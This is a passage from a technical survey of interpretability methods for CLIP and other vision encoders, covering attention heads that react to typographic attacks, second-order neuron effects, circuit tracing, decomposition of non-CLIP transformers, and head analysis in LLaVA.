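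Even within the late layers, the reading heads differ in which text they respond to. In one attacked picture, the attribution map for L10H7 in ViT-B/16 covered the word "cauliflower" on a neon sign, while the map for L11H11 covered it only partly. On the melon with the note, the map for L11H11 covered the word "pot", but the map for L10H7 did not. A head that seems inactive on one kind of writing may matter for another, so the pictures used in the search should include varied fonts, sizes and positions.

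A head that reads written words may also do other things. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) studies Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, and finds heads whose removal destroys the model's ability to transcribe text. When the prompt asks for something else, the same heads attend to animals and objects. CLIP's reading heads may not behave the same way, since its image encoder receives no prompt, but the finding is a reason to test an encoder with suppressed heads on more than object classification.

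Units smaller than a head might separate reading from the head's other functions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) adjusts individual dictionary features and also reports strong results against typographic attacks, but only 10–15% of the features in the deeper layers could be steered.

### When the task is to read

Suppressing the reading heads makes sense when writing should never affect the answer. Hufe and colleagues give the example of WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for classifying photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading words to the pictures lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised accuracy on these pictures to 81.4%, and accuracy on clean pictures barely changed.

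Suppressing these heads makes the encoder worse at recognizing words. Hufe and colleagues tested this on IIIT5K, a set of cropped pictures of words, where CLIP chooses the correct word from a short list. Accuracy fell by 30.5 points in ViT-B, to 25.0%, and by 12.2 points in ViT-H, to 51.3%. The remaining accuracy shows that the encoders can still read some words, but the losses would matter for searching by a shop's name or moderating memes. Clean accuracy on ImageNet does not reveal these losses.

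The Virginia group did not measure this loss. Its adaptive version probably wouldn't prevent it, because a large output from a reading head indicates that a picture contains writing, whether or not that writing is misleading. A street sign could trigger the suppression just as an attack does.

The defense is also limited to the class token. Many vision-language models pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, and Dyslexify leaves the writing in those tokens intact. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of reading heads to zero for all tokens in the image encoders of seven such models, which raised average accuracy on attacked questions by at most 1.7 points. In a test on Gemma 3 12B in the group's other paper, random heads from the same layers worked about as well as the reading heads on two of the three difficulty levels.

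Lu and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and edit the picture. Their software finds writing that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing the writing with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, that answer replaces the original one. If the answers differ, as is likely when the question is about a sign, the software keeps the original. Across four vision-language models, this corrected 67.9–75.0% of the errors caused by attacks and made 0.5–1.1% of previously correct answers wrong.

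## Following neurons through the later attention heads

The direct sum attributes to MLPs very little of the information that late heads copy to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore followed their study of heads with a method, presented at ICLR 2025, that traces single neurons through those heads. ViT-L/14 has 98,304 MLP neurons, compared with 384 heads.

### Why ablating a neuron can mislead

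A simpler way to include later layers is to replace a neuron's activation with its average and run the rest of the encoder again. The change in the image embedding is then almost entirely the neuron's indirect effect. But this method can make an important neuron look unimportant. Other neurons may already supply the same information, so removing one loses little. Later components may also compensate by changing their own output, which is called self-repair. If a neuron normally adds 3 to the score for "dog", and a later head adds 2 more than usual once the neuron is removed, the measured effect is only 1.

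Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers knocked out an attention layer, another attention layer often partly compensated, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the predicted word lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* points out that if a component has a large direct effect but the network fully compensates for its loss, it is unclear whether to call the component important. Repair is usually incomplete, though, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation can still find the most important ones, but it is less reliable for borderline cases.

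The apparent amount of repair may also depend on the substitute value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats that value as setting the size of a dose, and some doses push the network outside its normal range, where its reaction may be weak evidence of how it works on ordinary inputs.

### The second-order effect

Gandelsman and colleagues take each attention head's contribution from a normal run of the encoder and calculate how much of it came from a given neuron, so they don't need to rerun the encoder.

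Suppose that neuron n in layer l has activation p_i on token i. It adds p_i · w to that token, where w is the neuron's fixed output vector. Head h in a later layer l′ copies this along with the rest of the token, so the same attention weight α, matrix W_VO and projection P apply to it. Adding up the neuron's share over all tokens and all later heads gives its *second-order effect* on picture I:

φ_n(I) = Σ_{l′ > l} Σ_h Σ_i [p_i · α(i, l′, h)] · [P · W_VO(l′, h) · w]

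The first bracket is a number that depends on the image and is large when the neuron is active on a token the head attends to. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the encoder's weights, so it is computed just once for each neuron-head pair. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) keeps these pairs separate in CLIP's ResNet encoders.

In an invented example, two attention heads, A and B, come after a neuron. The neuron's fixed vector is (1, 0) through head A and (0, 1) through head B. It is active on a single token in each image.

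| Picture | Activation | Attention from A | Attention from B | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (1.0, 0.2) |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (1.2, 0.4) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

In picture 3, the neuron is as active as in picture 2, but it has no second-order effect because neither head attends to its token. In the first two pictures, the effects point in similar directions. They would point in exactly the same direction if the heads always divided their attention in the same ratio, or if the two fixed vectors were parallel.

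The full formula also includes the normalization before each attention block and at the end of the encoder. As with the heads, the researchers use the scales recorded for that picture and divide the constants equally. The scales change the length of the fixed vectors but not their direction.

### What the formula leaves out

The second-order effect counts only paths that run from a neuron through one later attention head and then directly to the output. It omits the neuron's effect on what later MLPs compute. It also omits paths through two heads, where a head in a middle layer copies the neuron's output to another patch and a later head copies it from there to the class token.

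It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although later heads compute them from tokens that the neuron has changed. Gandelsman and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with interactions between neurons.

Register neurons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 can change which patches the class token attends to. When Jiang and colleagues used these neurons to move an outlier token to a randomly chosen patch, the class token's strongest attention moved there too. The same edit to random neurons had little effect. A register neuron's second-order effect would include whatever the heads copy from its output vector, but not this change in attention. Jiang and colleagues also placed outliers on patches with misleading writing, which masks what those patches contain, and they report that this improved robustness to typographic attacks by 43%.

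### Results for ViT-B/32

Gandelsman and colleagues mainly studied OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. They replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer at a time with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, counted from zero. The attention blocks with the largest direct effects are in layers 9 to 11, so the neurons that matter most by this measure come just before the heads that matter most. In the LAION version of ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

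The researchers compared second-order effects with indirect effects for layer 9 of ViT-B/32. The last column gives the share of the variance in a neuron's effect explained by the first principal component.

| Effect | Accuracy after mean-ablation (%) | Variance along one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6 | 48.2 |
| Indirect | 52.3 | 11.0 |

For comparison, Radford and colleagues reported about 63% accuracy for the intact encoder, using their own prompts. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in accuracy from ablating indirect effects to self-repair. Redundancy within layer 9 can't explain it, because both ablations cover all of the layer's neurons at once.

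But self-repair may not explain the whole 22.7-point gap. The indirect ablation fixes the neurons' activations but lets attention vary between images, so what the heads copy from those neurons still varies a little. Mean-ablating the second-order effect removes that variation too. The indirect ablation also recalculates the normalization, whereas the second-order calculation probably keeps the recorded scales. Repeating the indirect ablation with the attention weights and scales frozen would show how much of the gap comes from later layers compensating.

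Each neuron's second-order effect is concentrated in a few pictures. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers ablated each neuron's effect on all pictures except those where it was largest, but it fell significantly when they ablated the effect only on the 100 pictures where it was largest. They conclude that a neuron matters for less than 2% of pictures, though that number probably reflects their choice of cutoff, since 100 is 2% of 5,000. The main finding is that a neuron can be described from a small set of pictures because its effect is concentrated in them.

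The researchers then replaced every neuron's second-order effect with a simpler version:

φ_n(I) ≈ x_n(I) · r_n + b_n

Here r_n is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, x_n(I) is a number for each picture, and b_n is the neuron's average effect. Accuracy barely changed, although one direction explains slightly less than half of the variance. The remaining variance may be irrelevant to choosing among ImageNet classes, or it may partly cancel out when the effects of thousands of neurons are added. Either way, one vector per neuron is enough for this task, and it is much easier to describe than a different vector for each picture.

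### Describing a neuron with a few texts

The direction r_n lies in the space shared with text, so a weighted sum of text directions can approximate it:

r_n ≈ γ_1 t_1 + γ_2 t_2 + … + γ_m t_m

To find the texts and weights, Gandelsman and colleagues use *orthogonal matching pursuit*, a greedy algorithm from 1993:

1. Start with the whole of r_n as the remainder.
2. Choose the text direction that is most closely aligned with the remainder, in either sense.
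3. Recalculate the weights of all the chosen texts so that their sum comes as close to r_n as possible.
4. Subtract this sum from r_n to get the new remainder, and return to step 2 until there are m texts.

TextSpan looks for directions along which many vectors vary, whereas matching pursuit describes one vector. The weights can be negative, unlike those in SpLiCE.

Step 3 distinguishes the algorithm from ordinary matching pursuit. Suppose a neuron's direction is (1, 0.4), and the text directions are (1, 0) for "yacht" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cabriolet", a car with a folding roof. "Yacht" has the higher inner product, 1.0 against 0.92, so the algorithm chooses it first, with a weight of 1.0. The remainder is (0, 0.4), so it chooses "cabriolet" next. Ordinary matching pursuit would keep the weight of 1.0 for "yacht" and give "cabriolet" 0.32, which would not reproduce the neuron's direction exactly.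 Recalculating both weights gives 0.7 for "yacht" and 0.5 for "cabriolet", which removes the error. After each recalculation, the new remainder is at right angles to every text direction chosen so far, so the algorithm never chooses the same text twice. This is why the method is called orthogonal matching pursuit.

The researchers tried three description pools: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and a pool of class descriptions like the one they had used for heads. They replaced each r_n in layer 9 with its approximation and measured accuracy with 4 to 128 texts per neuron. Class descriptions did better than single words with few texts, but this advantage disappeared as the number grew. With 128 texts, accuracy came close to the original.

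This test is more demanding than the one for heads, where 60 texts nearly span the 64 dimensions available to a head. The shared space of ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions, so 128 texts can't reproduce an arbitrary vector. But a list of 128 weighted texts is too long to take in, and good accuracy with the whole list doesn't show that its first few entries describe the neuron well. The published lists give four texts per neuron and the signs of their weights, but omit the sizes, which would show how much of the direction those four texts cover.

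Some of the lists have a clear theme. The first four words for neuron 4 in layer 9 are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all fit winter. Those for neuron 2914 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures on which it has the largest effect include both cars and boats. Neither vehicles nor luxury covers everything in its list from the class descriptions, which includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, a large breed of dog. Gandelsman and colleagues take such mixtures as evidence that neurons are polysemantic. The top 50 pictures for each neuron also show concepts that the four texts miss. Because unrelated concepts share neurons, someone who knows which concepts overlap can use one to mislead the model about another.

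### Segmenting with neurons

Researchers can also use the text directions to choose neurons for a class, then use those neurons' activations as a map. Gandelsman and colleagues take the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions r_n have the largest inner products with the class name, ignoring the sign. They average these neurons' activations on each patch, rescale the averages to the range 0 to 1, and count every patch above 0.5 as part of the object.

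They tested the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, the same dataset they had used for patch contributions in 2023. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| Patch contributions from heads | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |

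The neurons lead the head-based maps by 1.6 points in pixel accuracy, 0.9 in mIoU and 0.8 in mAP. These gains are small and hold only within this table. The head-based maps have an mIoU of 58.1 here but had 54.5 in 2023, so the setup must have changed. Comparing the neurons with the 2023 figure would make their mIoU lead look five times as large.

In the published examples, the neuron maps cover more of each object, while the head-based maps highlight its most distinctive parts. The wider coverage helps with outlines, but the neuron maps explain the image embedding less well. They leave out the attention weights, so a patch can be bright even if no late head copied anything from it, and the values don't add up to the class score. The neurons are also chosen without regard to sign, so some may push the embedding away from the class. If such a neuron responds to something in the background,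 it brightens the wrong part of the map.

### Tracing circuits through more layers

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together produce some behavior of a network. Second-order effects give circuits with one intermediate step. Since 2025, several groups have traced longer circuits, mostly using learned features instead of neurons.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a reason for this choice. Its researchers trained sparse dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labels. They rated learned features and raw neurons without knowing which was which, and asked 16 people from outside the field to do the same. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. Similarly, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* shows CLIP's own neurons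 responding to a mix of pictures, while learned features respond to blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and writing.

To build a circuit for one picture, the residual replacement model starts with the features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then uses gradients to estimate which features in the previous layer most influenced those, and repeats this back to the first layer. In one example from the transformer trained on labels, green features appear first, round shapes by layer 6, round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

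*Faithfulness* measures how much of the network's behavior such a circuit preserves:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full) − m(empty)]

Here m is the score for the class, and components outside the circuit take a typical value from the dataset. A faithfulness of 100% means the circuit alone gives the original score. For CLIP, circuits of neurons averaged 32.4% over a range of sizes, compared with 25.0% for random neurons. Circuits of learned features reached 82.3%, compared with 27.0% for random features. Much of the feature circuits' score depends on a correction for noisy gradients, without which they scored 52.2%. The model follows the residual stream from layer to layer and skips the individual heads and MLPs, so it shows that a green feature influences an apple feature but not which head or neuron connects them.

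Two papers from 2026 study the MLPs using a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of sparse features computed from each MLP's input and trained to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replace CLIP's MLP outputs with these predictions. On ImageNet-100, the intact ViT-B/32 scores 80.4%. Replacing all the MLP outputs for the class token gives 80.9%, and doing so for every token in layers 7 to 11 gives 80.4%. Replacing them for every token in all 12 layers lowers accuracy to 68.9%.

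The class token result is less impressive than it looks, because the MLPs' direct contributions to the class token matter little in other CLIP encoders. The patch tokens are the harder test, and errors from early layers accumulate there. Chatzoudis and colleagues also found that the transcoder's prediction for the class token draws on many earlier layers, while its prediction for a patch token depends mostly on the same layer. They leave modeling the attention heads to future work.

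Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a transcoder for CLIP's ViT-B/32 to connect features across layers. They calculate the strength of each connection from the transcoder's weights and multiply it by how often the two features are active together. Mean-ablating the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22. Accuracy fell only to 0.48 when they chose features by the weights alone, and to 0.50 when they chose them only by how often they were active together, so both parts contribute. Ablating random features raised accuracy to 0.66.

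They also tried to remove the background cue from Waterbirds. They found circuits for water and land backgrounds, kept the features common to both, and ablated the others. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 for SpLiCE. Accuracy on landbirds over land, the only other group they report, fell from 0.98 to 0.95. A general shift toward predicting "waterbird" could produce both changes, so without results for the two groups over water, we can't tell whether the classifier relies less on the background. These figures come from a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings, so they aren't comparable with the zero-shot results from ablating location heads.

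Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, study only the last step, from learned features of the final class token to the score for a text. They rank features by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that feature. Removing features in this order lowered the score faster than removing them by how well their directions match the text, which ignores how active each feature is in the picture. With their method, they found more than 220 cases in which CLIP relied on an unexpected feature. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine). This ambiguity is in the text, whereas a polysemantic neuron mixes concepts inside the image encoder. They acknowledge that looking only at the final class token may miss what happens in earlier layers.

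In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for the connections between encoder components that CLIP and other vision transformers need to recognize a given class. They also find circuits behind typographic attacks in CLIP. Comparing those circuits with the reading heads that other groups have suppressed could show which earlier components pass information about written words to those heads.

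## Applying the method to other encoders

The decomposition requires an encoder's output to split into a sum of contributions, and it requires text directions in the same space as that output. CLIP's vision transformers meet both requirements, but most other networks fail at least one. Vision transformers trained without captions have no text encoder. CLIP's ResNet encoders have one, but their output splits only at the last layer. Language models that accept images produce words instead of an image embedding, so researchers compare these models' attention heads with their vocabulary.

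### Vision transformers without a text encoder

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the method to five encoders. DeiT is a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, while DINO and DINOv2 were trained on images alone. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighboring patches between stages. MaxViT combines two restricted kinds of attention with convolutions.

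Working out the sum by hand for each design would be slow, so the researchers automated it. When software runs a network, it can record every operation in a *computation graph*. Their algorithm, RepDecompose, starts at the output and walks back through this graph:

1. At a linear operation such as a matrix multiplication, it decomposes the input and applies the operation to every term.
2. At an addition, it decomposes both inputs and keeps all the terms.
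3. At an operation that sums over heads or tokens, it keeps the summands as separate terms.
4. At a non-linear operation, it stops and returns the result as a single term.

Suppose the output is W(u + v + y), where u and v come from two attention heads and y comes from a non-linear function. The walk passes back through W, splits the addition, and returns Wu, Wv and Wy.

RepDecompose handles layer normalization the same way Gandelsman and colleagues did. As it traces back through the computational graph, it stops at the input to every attention block and MLP, so each term is a direct contribution. Otherwise, it would continue into earlier layers and return the longer paths involved in second-order effects. To keep the number of terms manageable, the researchers split the output only into heads, MLPs and tokens, and leave MaxViT's convolutional blocks whole.

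The tokens are those that enter a component, not patches of the original image. In Swin, a token in a late layer represents several merged patches, so its map is coarser. The maps still outlined objects better than those from older methods. Mean IoU was 52.9% for DeiT and 48.6% for DINO, compared with 47.9% and 45.4% for the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. For Swin and MaxViT, it was 43.4% and 42.4%, compared with 23.6% and 17.1% for Grad-CAM.

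### Mapping contributions into CLIP's space

RepDecompose gives DeiT's contributions in DeiT's own space, where CLIP's text directions mean nothing. A second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a linear map f_i for each component i. It runs the same pictures through both encoders and minimizes

L = E[1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀ f_i − I‖_F

Here c_i is the component's contribution, z_CLIP is CLIP's image embedding of the same picture, and E is the average over pictures. The first part is small when the sum of the mapped contributions points the same way as CLIP's embedding. The second part is zero when every map is *orthogonal*, meaning that it preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The researchers set λ to 1/768. Training needs pictures but no labels.

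The second part is needed because the first depends only on the sum, so the individual maps could still distort what each component does. Suppose a head's contributions vary by 3 along a shape direction and by 1 along a texture direction. A map that halves the first and multiplies the second by 4 turns these into 1.5 and 4, so TextSpan would label a shape head with textures. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the only maps that always preserve the order of lengths, both within a component and between components, are orthogonal maps multiplied by a constant shared by all components.

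The penalty only pushes the maps toward this ideal. If CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the other encoder's, some vectors have to get shorter, however strong the penalty is. This would happen when mapping DeiT's 768 dimensions to the 512 of CLIP's ViT-B/16.

### Checking the labels on DeiT

The researchers could check the result on DeiT because its classifier has one vector for each ImageNet class in DeiT's own space. They ran TextSpan on these vectors to get ten reference labels for each component without using CLIP. They then mapped the contributions into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan again on CLIP's text directions for the same class names, and counted exact matches.

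| Method | Labels that match the reference (%) | Cosine distance from CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8.0 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 15.5 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 18.5 | 0.17 |

Two lists of ten labels drawn at random from 1,000 classes would match on 1% of their labels on average, so CompAlign does recover information. But more than four out of five labels differ from the reference. Most of the improvement comes from using separate maps, and the orthogonality penalty adds only 3 points.

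Exact matching is a harsh test because it gives no credit for a similar class. For example, one component's reference list consists of furniture and rooms, including a wardrobe, a library and a bathtub. CompAlign's list for it has three exact matches and two near ones (a filing cabinet and a bookstore), but also a snorkel, a red wolf and a kind of mushroom. A reader could probably guess the theme from this list but shouldn't rely on any single label. TextSpan's choices may also vary with the images used, so comparing its choices on two different samples in DeiT's own space would show how high the match rate could realistically be.

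### Scoring components instead of naming them

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many components encode the same feature and that one component can encode several. In Swin and MaxViT, each component responds only weakly to any given feature, but together the components encode it well. The researchers therefore score every component-feature pair on a continuous scale instead of assigning each component a role.

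They describe a feature by a few examples. For location these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They turn the texts' directions into k directions at right angles to each other, b_1 to b_k, and compute

score(i, feature) = (1/k) Σ_j corr[f_i(c_i) · b_j, z′ · b_j]

where z′ is the sum of all the mapped contributions and corr is the correlation over pictures. A component scores high if its contribution rises and falls along these directions together with the whole representation.

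Correlation ignores the size of a component's contributions, so a component that contributes very little can score as high as one that matters a great deal. A component can also score high because it responds to a related feature. For example, one that responds to fish would probably correlate with the "sea" direction, since fish often appear in water.

The researchers tested the score by comparing its rankings with those from a second measure. This measure is how closely a component's similarity to a text follows the similarity CLIP computes between the picture and that text. The table shows the average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

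| Encoder | Ranking components for a feature | Ranking features for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

Agreement on components is highest for animals and locations, and lowest for shape in DINOv2, at 0.51. The two measures aren't independent, because both use the mapped contributions and CLIP's text directions, and CompAlign trained the maps so that the sum of those contributions would resemble CLIP's embedding. The correlations show that the score is consistent with CLIP, but an error in the maps would affect both measures.

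An image search gives more independent evidence because it compares pictures in the encoder's own space, without the maps. The researchers used the scores to choose components that are much more relevant to one feature than to any other, then searched with only those components. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components returned leopards and the "fabric" components returned other glossy bags. The encoders therefore have some specialized components of their own, although these are selected examples and the researchers tuned the number of components for each picture.

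### Ablating layers and removing the background cue

Mean-ablating layers cumulatively, starting from the last, also shows how information is spread over components. ImageNet accuracy quickly falls to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT it falls gradually and reaches zero only after more than half the layers are ablated. MaxViT loses very little accuracy without its last four layers. The four encoders with the gradual decline were all trained on ImageNet, which suggests that training on the same kind of images as the test leads an encoder to store useful features in many layers. DINO was trained without labels, so labels can't be the reason. But CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far larger datasets, which could explain the difference instead, and two encoders are too few to tell. Examining only the last four attention blocks, as Gandelsman and colleagues did in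 CLIP, would miss much of what DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT use.

For Waterbirds, the researchers ablated the ten components in each encoder whose location scores were highest relative to their bird scores. They rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained a bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last two columns show how many points accuracy falls when a bird is on the wrong background.

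| Encoder | Worst-group accuracy | Background gap, waterbirds | Background gap, landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 25.2 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 9.4 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 18.5 → 3.3 | 15.0 → 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.7 → 0.8 | 2.9 → 1.9 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 15.5 → 11.8 | 10.1 → 7.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 16.3 → 12.8 | 19.3 → 12.9 |

Both gaps shrink in every encoder, so the classifiers rely less on the background. The ablation almost removes the background cue from DINO but closes only a fifth to a third of the gaps in Swin and MaxViT. This fits the finding that single components matter less in the larger encoders. The ten ablated components are also a smaller share of the total in those encoders, at 7% of Swin's 134 and 6% of MaxViT's 156, compared with 15% of the 65 that the researchers separated in DINO. The experiment has no control that ablates random components,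 although ablating random components produced a large part of the gain in the original CLIP test.

### Pairs of neurons and heads in CLIP's ResNets

CLIP's ResNet encoders need no CompAlign, because they share a space with CLIP's text encoder. But ResNets apply non-linear functions to their running sum, so *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Edmund Bu and Yossi Gandelsman) decomposes only the attention layer after the last block.

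The last block outputs a grid of positions, each with one activation per neuron. *Attention pooling* turns this grid into the image embedding. It averages all the positions to make a class token, adds a learned position vector to every token, and runs a single attention layer. The layer's output for the class token is the image embedding:

image embedding = Σ_h Σ_i a(i, h) · z_i · W_VO(h)

Here z_i is token i, written as a row, and a(i, h) is the attention that head h gives it. No later MLP adds anything, so this sum is complete apart from constants.

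RN50x16, the encoder they mainly studied, has only 48 heads in this layer, so each has to carry many concepts. For example, TextSpan describes head 35 with "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". To get smaller units, Bu and Gandelsman use the fact that each row of W_VO(h) belongs to one neuron. The contribution of neuron n through head h is

r(n, h) = [Σ_i a(i, h) · z_i,n] · W_VO(n, h)

The bracket is a single number for each image, and W_VO(n, h) is a fixed vector. Each neuron-head pair therefore adds its own fixed direction to every embedding, in varying amounts. Apart from constants, this follows from the formula, but Bu and Gandelsman present it as an experimental finding because ImageNet accuracy is 70.7% when they replace each pair's contribution with one principal component. A whole neuron acts through 48 fixed vectors in changing proportions, and representing each neuron with one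 direction lowers accuracy to 66.9%. Using four directions raises it to 70.0%.

The formula doesn't show how many pairs matter, so Bu and Gandelsman ranked them by the size of their largest contributions and mean-ablated the bottom 80%. Accuracy fell by only about 5%. When they kept just a tenth of the units, accuracy was almost 38 points higher with pairs as the units than with neurons. Some advantage is inevitable, because keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs, including the unimportant ones, but the size of the gap suggests that most neurons affect the embedding mainly through a few heads. The top 20% still includes more than 29,000 pairs, far too many to examine one by one.

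Some neuron-head pairs represent a narrower concept than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. The pair's text labels don't show this. The first three are "butterfly", "roses" and "grizzlies", and "roses" has a negative weight. To find such pairs, Bu and Gandelsman had ChatGPT compare the top pictures, then inspected about five pairs for each of six neurons. They found several for every neuron, but some pairs respond to unrelated things.

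They also used the pairs for multi-class segmentation on PASCAL Context. For each class, they select the pairs whose directions best match its name, multiply each neuron's activation map by the corresponding head's patch map for that class, and sum the results. This gives 26.2 mIoU, compared with 22.8 for MaskCLIP on the same encoder. Head maps alone give 24.7, so the neurons add 1.5 points. The best result needs 20,000 pairs, while the 100 best-matching pairs give only 20.0, so a handful of well-labeled units isn't enough. SC-CLIP, which uses CLIP's ViT-B/16, reaches 40.1.

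A second application tracks changes in a collection of pictures. In Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs sorted by model year, Bu and Gandelsman chose five pairs for "yellow" and five for "convertible" and measured the share of each embedding's length that came from those pairs. The average correlation with the true labels was 0.85 for yellow and 0.71 for convertible. One run of the encoder also gives the contributions for every other concept, so the method takes little compute on large collections. But they report correlations for only these two concepts, both of which are easy to see.

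Patch maps from these encoders have their own version of the register problem. The class token attends very strongly to the last position in the grid, whatever the image shows there. Editing a few neurons to move this attention elsewhere improved segmentation by 0.36 points with 100 pairs, but the benefit disappeared with more pairs.

### Heads in models that write text

*Head Pursuit* studies generative vision-language models such as LLaVA, but it examines the heads of the language model, which receives the patch tokens and generates the answer. Its results therefore concern how the model describes an image and provide little information about the image encoder.

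The description pool is the model's unembedding matrix, which has one direction for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The researchers collect each head's outputs over many inputs and apply *simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit*. This algorithm works like the orthogonal matching pursuit used for neurons, but it finds one list of words for all the outputs. In each round, it sums each word's absolute inner products with the parts of the outputs not yet fitted, adds the word with the largest total to the list, and refits the weights for every input.

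That makes it nearly the same as TextSpan, which also chooses texts greedily for many vectors at once. The main difference is that TextSpan scores texts by variance, which is unaffected by a constant offset, while the printed version of this algorithm sums absolute values without subtracting the average.

For the invented head with contributions (3, 11), (3, 9), (−3, 11) and (−3, 9), TextSpan chooses "red" first because the contributions vary most along it. Simultaneous matching pursuit adds up absolute values, which total 12 for "red" and 40 for "round", so it chooses "round" first even though that contribution varies little. Subtracting the head's average beforehand would make the two methods agree here.

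To find heads for a concept, the researchers restrict the vocabulary to relevant words, such as a dataset's class names, and rank heads by the share of variance those words explain. They then multiply the selected heads' outputs by −1 while the model runs. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it reverses each head's contribution instead of removing it, and it includes indirect effects. As a control, they invert random heads, with the same number from each layer, and take the median of ten draws.

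The table shows how much of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's original accuracy remains, in percent.

| Dataset | 16 selected heads | 16 random heads | 32 selected heads | 32 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 | 100 | 12 | 99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25 | 100 | 17 | 102 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1 | 93 | 3 | 88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64 | 88 | 42 | 74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 82 | 100 | 46 | 93 |
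| DTD (textures) | 94 | 99 | 58 | 96 |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones on most datasets. Similar tasks also share heads. For example, inverting the heads selected for MNIST or SVHN reduces accuracy on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

The results don't show whether the model stops recognizing the object or only stops naming it. The researchers chose the heads by how well they matched the class names, and an answer counts only if it repeats a class name exactly. A model that recognized a stop sign but couldn't write its name would score zero. Asking the model to choose between numbered options would help distinguish these possibilities.

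The effect on captions is more selective. On photographs from Flickr30k, inverting 16 heads reduced color words to 18% of their original number, and sentiment and quantity words to 10% each. The captions kept 83–98% of their original score for agreement with human captions. Inverting random heads did not make any of the three kinds of word less common. In one example, a caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater lost only the word "pink". Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 raised color words to 244% of their original number, sentiment words to 457% and quantity words to 161%.

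The classification results also hold in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But 32 heads is too many for a clean test in Gemma and Qwen, because inverting 32 random heads leaves only 41% and 38% of the original accuracy on traffic signs, respectively.

### SigLIP, medical, video and audio encoders

Few studies apply the method beyond these cases. A short search in October 2026 found none that label the heads of a SigLIP, medical, video or audio encoder with text in this way. Two 2026 papers, *From Weights to Concepts* and *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, both apply the decomposition to CLIP's own vision transformers.

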